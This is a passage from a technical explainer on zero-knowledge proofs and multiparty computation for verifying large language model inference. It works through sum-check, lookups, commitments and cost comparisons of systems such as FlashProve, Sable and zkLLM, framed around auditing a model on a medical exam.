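A(1, 0) is 3, the entry in the second row and first column of A. The formula also has values at points where the matrix has no entry, such as A(2, 4) = 9. Changing a single entry of the matrix changes the formula's value at nearly all of these points, so checking the formula at one random point is enough to expose almost any error.

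The protocol then runs like this:

1. The auditor picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The claimed product gives C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. If C really is A × B, the rule for multiplying a row by a column holds at this point too, so A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3) must equal 100. It does, since 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.
3. The auditor doesn't calculate these two products. The developer sends the polynomial g(z) = A(2, z) × B(z, 3), which is (5 + z)(8 + 2z) = 40 + 18z + 2z². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
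4. The auditor picks a random value for z, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. It now needs only to confirm that A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) is 144, and 9 × 16 is.

With 51 in place of 50, C(2, 3) would be 106, and the developer would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. It could send 40 + 24z + 2z². At z = 4 this gives 168, but A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) is still 144, so the check fails. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false one passes the check with probability at most 2 in 101.

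In a larger product where A has 1,024 columns, the sum in step 2 has 1,024 terms, and the two sides repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times. Each round fixes one binary digit of the column number at a random value, which halves the number of terms to 512, then 256, and so on until a single product remains. In measurements in the Georgetown slides, the messages came to only 264 bytes for matrices of this size.

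| Matrix size | Ordinary multiplication | Extra time for the prover | Time for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2.17 s | 0.03 s | 0.09 s |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 18.23 s | 0.13 s | 0.30 s |

Doubling the size of the matrices makes the multiplication take about eight times as long, but the prover's extra work takes only about four times as long. The verifier spends most of its time calculating the two final values, A(2, 4) and B(4, 3) in the example, from the matrices. When the matrices are secret, the developer supplies these values and proves that they match the matrices it committed to, which leaves the auditor with even less work.

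### From one layer to the whole network

A network is a chain of such products, and the proof goes through it backwards. It starts with a claim about the last layer's output, which the auditor knows. Sum-check turns this into one claim about the layer's weights and one about its input. The auditor checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The input is the previous layer's output, so the procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches a claim about the tokens of the question, which the auditor can check directly.

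GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, does this for any calculation arranged in layers. According to Peng and colleagues, many zkML systems build on sum-check and GKR because neural networks are layered. In the original protocol, each layer reads only from the one before, so a weight used in layer 40 would have to pass through 39 layers first. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, uses a variant that lets every layer read its weights directly. The variant comes from zkCNN, an earlier system for image classifiers.

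Other designs produce a separate proof for each piece of the model. *NANOZK* describes one proof of constant size per transformer layer, and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs for single operations and joins them into a proof of the whole model. The auditor must check that the commitment to one piece's output is also the commitment to the next piece's input. Otherwise, the developer could prove the first layer on the exam question and the second on activations from an easier question.

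### Lookup arguments

Sum-check covers additions and multiplications. The developer uses a lookup argument, a proof that committed values appear in a public table, for exponentials, ReLU and rounding.

In an earlier example, the developer had to show that a remainder lay between 0 and 3. Suppose it has three remainders to prove: 2, 0 and 2. It counts how often each table entry occurs (0 once, 2 twice, 1 and 3 never) and commits to the remainders and the counts. Only then does the auditor pick a random number, say 5. The two sides compare two sums modulo 101, where 1/7 is 29 because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves a remainder of 1, and 1/5 is 81:

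- over the remainders: 1/(5 + 2) + 1/(5 + 0) + 1/(5 + 2) = 29 + 81 + 29 = 139
- over the table: 1 × 1/(5 + 0) + 2 × 1/(5 + 2) = 81 + 58 = 139

If one of the remainders were 7, the sum over the remainders would contain 1/(5 + 7), a term that no table entry produces. The two sums would then agree for only a few of the auditor's possible numbers, whatever counts the developer had committed to.

LogUp suits sum-check because both sides of its equation are sums. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) adapts it for GPUs, processing all the entries of a matrix in parallel.

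A table for a function has two columns, so the proof uses another random factor to combine each row into a single number. If the factor is 10, the ReLU row for input 5 and output 5 becomes 5 + 10 × 5 = 55, and the row for −3 and 0 becomes −3 + 10 × 0 = −3. If a developer claimed that ReLU turns −3 into 3, the result would be −3 + 10 × 3 = 27, which is not in a table for inputs from −5 to 5.

The counts must stay smaller than the modulus. If the developer used the false remainder 7 exactly 101 times, these terms would add up to 101/(5 + 7), which is 0 modulo 101, and the sums would still match. Sable works modulo about 2.1 billion, and Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens. Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 1.07 billion and keeps separate counts for each chunk.

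Large ranges need another method, because a table with a row for every 32-bit number would take too much space. Qu and colleagues use Lasso, a lookup argument that splits such a number into parts and looks each up in a small table. With four parts of eight bits, four lookups in a table of 256 rows replace one in a table of 4.3 billion. Their paper reports that the prover can supply a quotient or a square root and have it checked with a single range test, where earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of conditions.

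### Attention

A lookup table cannot hold softmax, because each output depends on a whole row of scores. If a row had 1,000 scores with 256 possible values each, the table would need 256¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Sun and colleagues break attention into steps that sum-check and small tables can handle:

1. The developer proves the product of queries and keys, Q·Kᵀ, with sum-check.
2. It shifts each row of scores by a constant, so that the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the constant is about 2.41 and the shifted scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Softmax is then just the exponential of each entry.
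3. It splits each shifted score into digits and looks up the exponential of each digit. For −2.41, it multiplies e⁻² × e⁻⁰·⁴ × e⁻⁰·⁰¹ and gets 0.1353 × 0.6703 × 0.9900, or about 0.09. Three tables with ten rows replace one with 1,000.
4. It proves that the shares in each row add up to one.
5. It proves the product of these shares and the values V with sum-check.

The fourth step saves the developer from proving how it calculated the constant, which would mean proving a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Because a larger constant makes every share smaller, only one constant makes the row add up to one, apart from rounding.

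Attention computes a score between each token and every earlier one, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. In Sable, attention accounts for about half of the proving work at 16,384 tokens.

### Opening the commitments

After these steps, the auditor uses polynomial commitments to check the few remaining claims, which have the form "the committed matrix has the value 9 at this point". In KZG, the public parameters contain the powers of the secret number τ in a disguised form. People can add the disguised powers and multiply them by known numbers, but they cannot recover the original powers. The commitment to a polynomial p is p(τ) in the same disguised form.

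If τ is 10, the polynomial from before, p(x) = 3 − x − 2x² + x³, has the value p(τ) = 793. To prove that p(7) = 241, the developer divides p(x) − 241 by x − 7, which gives x² + 5x + 34. This quotient equals 184 at τ, and the developer sends that value in disguised form. The auditor checks that 184 × (10 − 7) + 241 = 793 without seeing the 10. If p(7) were not 241, the division would leave a remainder, and the developer would have no quotient polynomial to evaluate.

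Someone who knows τ can forge a proof without doing the division. To claim falsely that p(7) is 240, they need a number q for which q × 3 + 240 equals 793 modulo 101. The number 16 works, because 16 × 3 + 240 is 288, and 288 and 793 both leave a remainder of 86 when divided by 101. An auditor who relies on a trusted setup therefore has to trust that no one kept τ.

Schemes based on hash trees have no such secret, but their proofs are much longer because they must contain all the opened values and the sibling hashes needed to check them against the root.

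### Replacing the auditor's random numbers with a hash

Up to this point, the auditor has picked the random numbers, so it has to be online and the exchange convinces nobody else. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the exchange. At each step, the developer applies a hash function to everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. In the sum-check example, it would hash its commitments and C to get the point (2, 3), then hash those together with g to get 4. A hospital can later recompute the hashes and check the proof without contacting the developer.

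The developer still has to fix C before learning the point, because changing a single entry of C gives an unpredictable new point. But the hash has to include everything the developer could vary. If it left out C, the developer could learn the point (2, 3) first and then enter 46 and 52 in the bottom row, which also gives C(2, 3) = 100.

A cheating developer can also make unlimited attempts in private. An auditor who catches a false proof can end the audit, but when a hash generates the challenges, the developer can change a random number in a commitment, get new challenges and try again until a false proof passes. With a success rate of 2 in 101, that takes about 50 attempts. The probability of success must therefore be so small that no computer could make enough attempts. Solberg calculates a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³, or 1 in 10³¹, for Sable. This figure accounts for a puzzle that every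 proof has to solve, which requires about a billion hash attempts. Sable's modulus would not provide enough possible challenges, so Sable draws them from a larger number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

Some zero-knowledge proofs require the exchange. In VOLE-based proofs, the two sides first set up matching secret random numbers, and Qu and colleagues point out that a hash cannot replace the auditor. These proofs are fast to produce but require gigabytes of communication, whereas a zkGPT proof is 101 kilobytes. For the medical exam, the more serious drawback is that the regulator could not pass such a proof on to a hospital.

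### Adding zero knowledge

The protocol so far does not keep the weights secret. The polynomial g(z) = 40 + 18z + 2z² depends on them, and the value A(2, 4) = 9 gives the auditor an equation in the four entries of A. Four such equations would usually be enough to calculate the entries.

The developer can mask its sum-check messages with a random polynomial, say s(z) = 7 + 30z + 12z². It commits to s and announces that s(0) + s(1) = 56. A random factor, say 2, then comes from the auditor or the hash, and the developer runs sum-check on g + 2s instead of g. It sends 54 + 78z + 26z², and the auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 100 + 2 × 56 = 212. Modulo 101, each coefficient of the masked polynomial is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever g was. At the end, the developer opens s(4) = 319. The masked polynomial is 782 at 4, so the auditor computes g(4) = 782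 − 2 × 319 = 144. The developer fixes s and the 56 before it learns the factor, so a lie about s cannot cancel a lie about g, except by luck.

The final values, 144 and 9, still depend on the weights, so a developer can leave them inside commitments and prove that the committed numbers satisfy the last equation. Song's system uses commitments to hide every number that depends on the weights, with fresh randomness for each proof.

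Another method builds the randomness into the commitment to the weights. If the developer adds three random coefficients before the four weights, any three opened values of the polynomial look random, but further openings begin to reveal the weights. The commitment can therefore be opened safely only a fixed number of times. Solberg gives a limit of 688,127 batches of proofs for FlashProve's hiding commitment. At 24 requests per batch, this agrees with the roughly 16 million requests after which the commitment expires.

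*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) states the formal requirement that someone who knows the secret number τ but not the weights must be able to produce proofs that look genuine. The forger who claimed that p(7) was 240 shows how this is possible. If an honest proof is indistinguishable from a forgery made without the weights, it cannot contain information about them.

The definition covers only what is in the proof. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, and that FlashProve does not address this.

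### Proving a long reply

Proving every run of the model separately, as in the exam-score system of South and colleagues, repeats a lot of work. If the question has 100 tokens and the reply has 500, the first run processes 100 tokens, the next 101, and the last 599, for a total of 174,750. In practice, models store the keys and values of earlier tokens so that each later run processes only one new token. But a proof of this faster procedure has to show that every stored value the model reads is the one it wrote earlier, which adds a great deal of work.

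The auditor already has the finished text, however, so the proof does not have to repeat the generation step by step. In a language model of this kind, the scores for each token depend only on the tokens before it. One run over the whole text therefore reproduces exactly the scores the model used to choose each token. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system that checks answers mostly by recomputing them and uses this shortcut to avoid slow token-by-token generation.

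*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to zero-knowledge proofs. The developer generates the reply normally, runs the model once over the question and reply together, and proves this one run. The developer also proves that each token of the reply had the highest score at the position before it. In the example, the proof covers 599 tokens instead of 174,750.

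This is enough because, if the model always picks the top-scoring token, the question determines the first token of the reply, the question and the first token determine the second, and so on, so only one reply passes the test. A developer who altered the tenth token could not prove that it had the top score after the first nine. Sable also covers random sampling, using a seed that the developer cannot choose freely.

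The proof must also show that the reply ended where the model stopped. Otherwise, in a safety test, a developer could cut a reply off just before the dangerous part. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts the beginning of a longer reply as complete, whereas Sable proves that a stopping rule ended the reply.

### Families of proof systems

Systems for proving inference differ in how they represent the network and in which commitments they use. A general circuit lists every operation separately. Groth16 and Halo2 are general-purpose proof systems that accept such circuits, and EZKL and the 2024 compiler ZKML translate neural networks into circuits for Halo2. These tools handle almost any network, but multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices requires about a billion multiplications in the circuit unless it uses a shortcut such as the random-vector check. Chen and colleagues estimate that proving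 one run of Llama-2-7B this way could take hundreds of hours.

Sum-check systems such as zkCNN, zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve avoid this overhead, but their designers have to write a protocol for each kind of layer. zkCNN, built for image classifiers, and zkLLM, built for language models, cannot prove inference for each other's models. Better engineering can also make proofs faster. Qu and colleagues made Thaler's protocol nearly ten times as fast by skipping zeros and using the fact that quantised weights are small numbers.

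ZKTorch supports 61 kinds of layer, including those of image classifiers and language models. It splits a model into basic blocks, such as matrix products and table lookups, commits to every block's inputs and outputs with KZG, and proves each block separately. It then merges the many small proofs by accumulation. In the simplest case, the developer wants to show that two numbers are both zero. The auditor picks a random factor, say 5, and checks that the first number plus five times the second is zero. If either number isn't zero, this holds for at most one factor. Real proofs contain products, so merging leaves cross terms that the developer also has to account for. Earlier accumulation schemes added one proof at a time, but ZKTorch merges pairs in parallel, so 1,024 proofs need ten rounds. Chen and colleagues report that this makes proving up to six times as fast.

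The table compares the families. The figures come from the systems' builders, except where the text below says otherwise.

| Family | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General circuits (Groth16, Halo2) | Longest for large models | Hundreds of bytes to kilobytes | Usually under a second | A new one for every circuit with Groth16; one reusable setup for Halo2 with KZG |
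| Sum-check with elliptic-curve commitments (zkLLM, zkGPT) | Minutes for one run of a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 to 200 kB | 1 to 3 seconds | Depends on the commitment scheme |
| Hash-based commitments (Sable, FlashProve) | Shortest per token for large models | 19 MB to 477 MiB | 17 to 56 seconds | None |
| Accumulation (ZKTorch) | Between general circuits and specialised systems | At least three times smaller than zkCNN's | One full check, plus a little work for each merged proof | One reusable setup |

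Anchuri and colleagues, who built a competing system, provide some outside support for the zkLLM figures. They measured a proof size of 183 kB and a checking time of 2.36 seconds for Llama-2-7B. ZKTorch is flexible but still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token for the same model.

The families also overlap. Sable uses sum-check for the layers and hash trees for the commitments. It is fast partly because its numbers fit into 31 bits, while zkLLM and zkGPT use numbers of about 255 bits, and partly because hashing takes much less time than the elliptic-curve operations behind KZG. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights, so its speed is not a fair measure of how long an audit of a secret model would take.

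The best proof depends on who will check it. A regulator that examines a few hundred answers can download proofs of 100 megabytes, but a hospital that wants to check every answer probably cannot. Developers can shrink a large proof by recursion, which means running the auditor's check themselves and publishing a short proof that it succeeded. This second proof has to cover every hash step in the check. For a 4,096-token Sable proof, that is 4.2 million steps, which Solberg had already reduced from 17.8 million. Solberg has built the part that proves the hash steps but not the complete system.

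When a model's weights are fixed, the prover can also avoid repeating some work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, which proves facts about a weight matrix once and reuses that proof in later multiplications. An auditor testing one committed model on 10,000 exam questions would benefit from this on each question.

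## What it costs to prove the output of a large language model

A developer who has to prove 10,000 exam answers needs to know what resources each proof requires. Builders of proof systems usually advertise one number, such as 15 minutes per run or 110 tokens per second, which is rarely enough to plan an audit.

### What a cost figure has to include

In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A run can process one token or thousands, so the proving time would be under 900 seconds per token if the run covered one token, and under 0.9 seconds per token if it covered 1,000.

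To compare two systems, an auditor has to know:

- the model, and how many of its weights it uses for each token
- the prover's processor and memory
- the length of the text, and how many of its tokens the proof checks
- how long the preparation takes and how many proofs it covers
- the size of each proof and the time it takes to check
- the normal run that serves as the baseline for the overhead

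The choice of baseline can greatly change a proof's reported overhead. A GPU generating a single reply is underused much of the time, but the same GPU can process far more tokens per second when it reads many prompts at once. The same proof therefore has a much smaller overhead when the baseline is single-reply generation.

### Results up to 2026

In 2023, the start-up Modulus Labs compared proof systems on small networks in *The Cost of Intelligence*. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds per token to prove the output of nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters. In 2025, ZKTorch needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, which has about 28,000 times as many parameters. Some of that gain may come from better hardware, but most of it must come from better proofs.

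Polyhedra (2025), which develops proof systems, announced zkPyTorch, a compiler that turns ordinary neural networks into circuits for a prover. The company reported proving times of about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B and 2.2 seconds per image for the classifier VGG-16, both on a single CPU core. Llama-3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as this version of VGG-16 but took only about 68 times as long, because an image classifier applies the same weights at many places in the picture. The Llama figure is uncertain because the preprint behind it describes no experimental set-up and has not been peer reviewed, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an overview of published results.

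Other teams worked on making proofs small. zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues presented in 2025, produces a 101-kilobyte proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes ZK-DeepSeek, which uses recursion to keep the proof the same size however large the computation and needs no trusted setup.

By 2026, builders were reporting proving times of less than half a second per token on GPT-2. zkAgent's builders report 0.40 seconds, and DeepProve's report about 0.34 seconds, or 174 tokens a minute. DeepProve's builders also report 86 tokens a minute on Google's Gemma 3. GPT-2 comes in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the difference between zkAgent and DeepProve means little unless both teams used the same size and the same machine.

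VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a much larger model, Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to a comparison by Anthropic that Infobae reports. That is about 51 seconds per token.

### FlashProve's figures

Anthropic tested FlashProve on the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) recommends such proofs for catching a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, and for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, a regulator could confirm that a company's hardware is answering requests.

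The test used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights that a third party had published. The prover ran on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, together with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of main memory. It processed texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these figures from the project's performance guide:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes.
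- Proving runs at 111 tokens per second, so a batch of 24 texts takes between 221 and 226 seconds.
- Each text gets its own proof of 18.78 MB.
- Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds with one, and needs no GPU.
- The auditor also downloads about 6.5 MB once for each commitment.

Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. The code is public, and anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face under Meta's licence, so an outsider with an H100 could repeat the test. But Ticong notes that FlashProve is described in the repository as an unmaintained research artefact.

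Anthropic says that FlashProve's hash-based commitments protect the proofs against quantum computers, which could break the elliptic-curve methods behind KZG. A FlashProve proof is nearly 190 times as large as a zkGPT proof, although it covers a far larger model.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to prove

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through all the weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative sets of weights, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring one or few. Maverick has 128 experts in each such layer and uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

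Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication per token, so the developer has to prove about 17 billion multiplications per token instead of 400 billion. The developer also has to prove that the router picked the right expert, since a dishonest developer could otherwise send a token to an expert that gives a more convenient answer. This proof involves comparing the experts' scores, much like proving that a token had the highest score.

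The saving applies to the multiplications but not to storage, because different tokens use different experts. A batch of 24 texts contains 24,576 tokens. If these were spread evenly over 128 experts, each expert would get 192, so the prover will probably need nearly all the weights at some point. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, which is too much for an 80 GB GPU. FlashProve keeps them in main memory and streams them through the GPU in pieces about the size of a layer (Help Net Security describes this step). The developer can therefore use one GPU to prove the output of a model that would normally need several to run.

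Batching also speeds up proving. FlashProve proves texts after the model has written them, so the developer can collect several and prove them together. Proving one text takes about 59 seconds, at 17.41 tokens per second, while proving 24 together takes only about four times as long. These times fit a fixed 52 seconds or so per batch plus roughly 7 seconds per text. The fixed part presumably includes work that all the texts share, such as loading the weights and opening their commitment. Larger batches help less, with 64 texts raising the speed only to 123 tokens per second, and according to the performance guide, batches of this size are unreliable on an 80 GB card.

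### What "70 to 95 times" compares

Anthropic measured FlashProve's overhead against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM ran Maverick on eight H100s in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. After adjusting for the number of GPUs, proving took about 72 times as long across the runs, as Help Net Security reports, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The overhead is larger under heavy load because vLLM then spends less GPU time on each token. For the overhead to be 72 times, vLLM must have processed about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU.

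That baseline is prompt processing, a reasonable match for FlashProve because both work through finished text in one pass. But providers also spend GPU time generating replies token by token, which is much slower. If a GPU generated 1,000 tokens per second, for example, proving them at 111 tokens per second would take about nine times as long.

The overhead is much higher for a developer who has to prove a single text immediately. Proving then runs at 17.41 tokens per second and takes 460 to 600 times as much GPU time as the same vLLM baseline.

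### What the medical exam would cost

FlashProve's main benchmark resembles a multiple-choice exam because it checks one generated token per text. Suppose each question takes as long as a 1,024-token text, and the developer has one H100.

For 200 questions, the proofs take about half an hour, less than the 39 minutes needed to commit to the weights. For 10,000 questions, they take about 26 hours. If renting the machine costs $3 an hour, that comes to less than $100.

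The auditor then has to download 188 GB of proofs. Checking them one after another, with 24 threads on each, takes 47 hours, longer than the developer took to generate them. Using 24 threads on a proof saves only 4 seconds over using one, so an auditor who gives each thread its own proof could finish in about two and a half hours, if the machine has enough memory.

Random checks on the answers that hospitals receive use far fewer resources. Detecting a 1% substitution rate with 99% probability takes 459 checks, which require a little over an hour of proving and 8.6 GB of downloads.

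The commitment expires after about 16 million requests. One H100 generating proofs continuously would reach that limit in nearly five years, and a thousand would reach it in less than two days.

### Limits on what FlashProve can prove

The window of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, has to hold the system prompt, the question and the reply. Most exam questions would fit, but a patient's records often would not. A long system prompt could fill the window by itself. An auditor would then have to test the model without its usual instructions, and the result would not cover the service as hospitals use it.

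A longer window would also increase the work of proving each token, because attention needs about 16 times as many scores per token in a text of 16,384 tokens as in one of 1,024. But attention is only about half of Sable's proving work at the longer length, so proving a token should take a little less than twice as much work as at the shorter length, if the rest of the work per token stays the same. The extra attention work alone would therefore not rule out longer texts.

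FlashProve also works only for mixture-of-experts models, so a developer with a dense model needs another system. It covers only the integer version of the model, with tokens chosen deterministically, so none of the 192 ordinary replies in Anthropic's test matched that version's output from start to finish.

The auditor also has to check which tokens a proof covers. Ticong points out that a proof applies only to the positions someone selected for checking. A developer could replace an earlier sentence in a reply with one the model never wrote, then prove only the last word. The proof would still be valid, because the model would have read the altered sentence as part of the text before that word. The auditor should therefore require a check on every token of any reply longer than one token. This should add little work for the developer. Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed, probably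 because the model's run already produces the scores for every position.

### Attestable's announcement

On 11 August 2026, nearly three months before FlashProve came out, the company Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding. It wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. According to noze, its technical post reports a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on one H100 with a single text of 16K tokens. Attestable labels the results as alpha and says that two limitations, the 16K window and the use of integers for matrix multiplication, are temporary.

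As of 12 August, Attestable had released nothing that outsiders could run or check and had not said which proof system it uses. In a November comparison, Anthropic gave Attestable's speed as 53 to 77 tokens per second and noted that the company had not published its code.

Gemma 4 31B is dense, so all 31 billion of its parameters work on every token, compared with 17 billion in Maverick. Multiplying speed by active parameters roughly compares the two provers. Attestable, at 53 tokens per second, handles about 1.6 trillion active parameters per second, and FlashProve about 1.9 trillion. Attestable's text is also 16 times as long, so attention takes more computation. If Attestable's figure is right, its prover is probably about as fast as FlashProve or faster, and it works on a kind of model that FlashProve cannot handle.

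An auditor cannot rely on that yet, because outsiders cannot judge how hard it would be to forge a proof, or whether the proofs hide the weights, without seeing the proof system or the code. An auditor would also need to know how large the proofs are and how long they take to check, since for 10,000 questions the auditor's work can exceed the developer's.

### Which figures can be compared

The figures in the table come from the systems' builders, except that Anthropic supplied the one for VerInf.

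| System | Model | Active parameters per token | Conditions | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model | 13 billion | One run of the model | Under 15 minutes for the whole run |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | Figure cited in *DiFR* | 2,646 s |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | One CPU core | 150 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | At most 1.5 billion | Average per token | 0.40 s |
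| DeepProve | GPT-2 | At most 1.5 billion | Average per token | 0.34 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 1,000 tokens | 51 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | One H100, one text of 16K tokens | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | One H100, one text of 1,024 tokens | 0.057 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | One H100, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s |

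VerInf and FlashProve are the easiest to compare because they proved the same model. FlashProve is about 900 times as fast when it proves a single text, which is the fairer comparison because VerInf proved only 1,000 tokens. With 24 texts at once, FlashProve is about 5,700 times as fast. Both ratios also depend on the hardware each prover used.

Attestable and FlashProve used the same type of GPU, so comparing them by active parameters gives a rough guide. The 24-text row is the better match because both provers then handle a similar number of tokens at once (about 16,000 and 25,000). The two GPT-2 rows are close enough that a different machine could reverse their order. The first three rows differ in model, hardware and method, so they show only that proving a model of this size took minutes or more.

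### Are proofs "infeasible" for large models?

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. In March, Anchuri and colleagues wrote that proofs of a full run "still appear to be infeasible", citing zkLLM's 15 minutes. Both papers propose ways to check a model's output with less computation, which gave the researchers a reason to stress how much full proofs require, but the open systems of the time supported their assessment. If VerInf ran on a single H100, its 51 seconds per token would be about 400,000 times vLLM's time.

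FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is far below "thousands of times slower", at least for one large mixture-of-experts model and short texts. Proving 10,000 exam answers is feasible, since it takes one GPU about a day, but proving everything a busy service does is still impractical. A provider that uses 1,000 GPUs to read prompts would need at least 72,000 more to prove the same work. Proving a random 1% of requests would add 72% to 94% to the GPU time, and proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9%.

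The evidence is weaker for dense models. Sable proves runs of Qwen2.5-32B on texts of 16,384 tokens, so the size of the computation is not an obstacle, but Sable does not hide the weights. The company Attestable claims to handle such models with zero-knowledge proofs, but nobody outside the company has been able to check this.

Developers also do not usually disclose how many parameters are active in their largest models. If computing time per token grows in proportion to that number, a model with ten times as many active parameters as Maverick would run at about 11 tokens per second on one H100. The 10,000-question exam would then take nearly 11 days, or about a day on ten GPUs.

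## Using multiparty computation when the test questions are secret

All the proofs so far require the developer to see the questions. If the questions must stay secret and the developer will not show its weights either, the two sides can run the model together on secret shares.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the auditor has an input of 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The developer splits the 7 into 60 and 48, keeps the 60 and sends the auditor the 48. The auditor splits the 5 into 90 and 16, sends the 90 and keeps the 16. To add the two numbers, each party adds the pieces it holds. The developer gets 150, which reduces to 49, and the auditor gets 64. These add up to 113, which reduces to 12. Addition is called free because the parties exchange no messages while adding. Multiplying a shared number by a public one doesn't require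 messages either, since each party can multiply its own piece.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder because the product (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) contains 60 × 16 and 48 × 90, which each combine one party's piece with the other's. The usual solution, which Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all split into pieces so that neither party knows a, b or c. Here the triple is (3, 4, 12).

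| | Developer's piece | Auditor's piece | Value modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 31 | 73 | 3 |
| b | 55 | 50 | 4 |
| c | 20 | 93 | 12 |
| x − a | 29 | 76 | 4 |
| y − b | 35 | 67 | 1 |
| x × y | 73 | 63 | 35 |

The parties show each other their pieces of x − a and y − b, so both learn the differences 4 and 1. Since x is a + 4 and y is b + 1, the product is c + 4b + a + 4 × 1, which is 12 + 4 × 4 + 3 + 4 × 1 = 35. Each party applies this formula to its own pieces, except that only the developer adds the final 4 × 1. The developer gets 20 + 4 × 55 + 31 + 4 = 275, which is 73 modulo 101, and the auditor gets 93 + 4 × 50 + 73 = 366, which is 63 modulo 101.

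The random a hides the weight, so the auditor learns nothing about it from the difference 4. But the parties can use each triple only once. If the same a also hid a weight of 10, the auditor would see the differences 4 and 7 and learn that the second weight was larger by 3.

A triple can also consist of matrices. With such a triple, each party sends about 2.1 million numbers to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, even though the product involves 1.07 billion multiplications. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* notes that this saving disappears when a model writes a reply token by token, because each step multiplies a matrix by a single vector.

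Many fast systems get their triples from a trusted dealer, a third party that never sees the weights or the questions. An auditor should choose the dealer as carefully as it would choose a third server. A dealer who told the auditor that a was 3 would reveal the weight, since 3 + 4 = 7. A dealer who gave out 13 instead of 12 as the product would change the result from 35 to 36.

Multiplying secret-shared data by public weights requires no communication between the parties, so a developer who has fine-tuned an open model can speed up the computation by leaving the original weights public. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann) secret-shares only a small set of added weights and keeps about 99% of the parameters in plain form. On the language model RoBERTa, it ran up to 1.6 times as fast as an earlier system that shares all the weights, and reduced the data sent by a factor of up to 1.6.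 The gain is modest because once a secret weight has influenced a value, every later nonlinear step has to run on shares.

### Why comparisons, softmax and truncation dominate

A single piece reveals nothing about the size of the number it belongs to. The pieces 60 and 48 stand for 7, while 60 and 38 stand for 98, which represents −3. To apply ReLU, the parties have to find the number's sign without revealing their pieces to each other. The basic method adds the pieces bit by bit inside the protocol, and each carry requires more multiplications and messages.

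Softmax requires many comparisons, because the parties first find the highest score in each row, then calculate exponentials and a division. Truncation, the rounding step after a fixed-point multiplication, also involves a comparison. Correct rounding depends on whether the pieces add up to more than the modulus, which the parties can't reveal without leaking information about the secret. So even a matrix product, which takes little work in itself, needs a truncation for every entry of the result.

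*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* attributes more than 88% of running time and communication to such steps in the fastest systems, which use a dealer or a third server, for a text of 2,048 tokens. In BumbleBee, a two-party system that has no such helper and multiplies matrices under homomorphic encryption, the multiplications instead take up to 95% of the time.

### Ways to make the expensive steps cheaper

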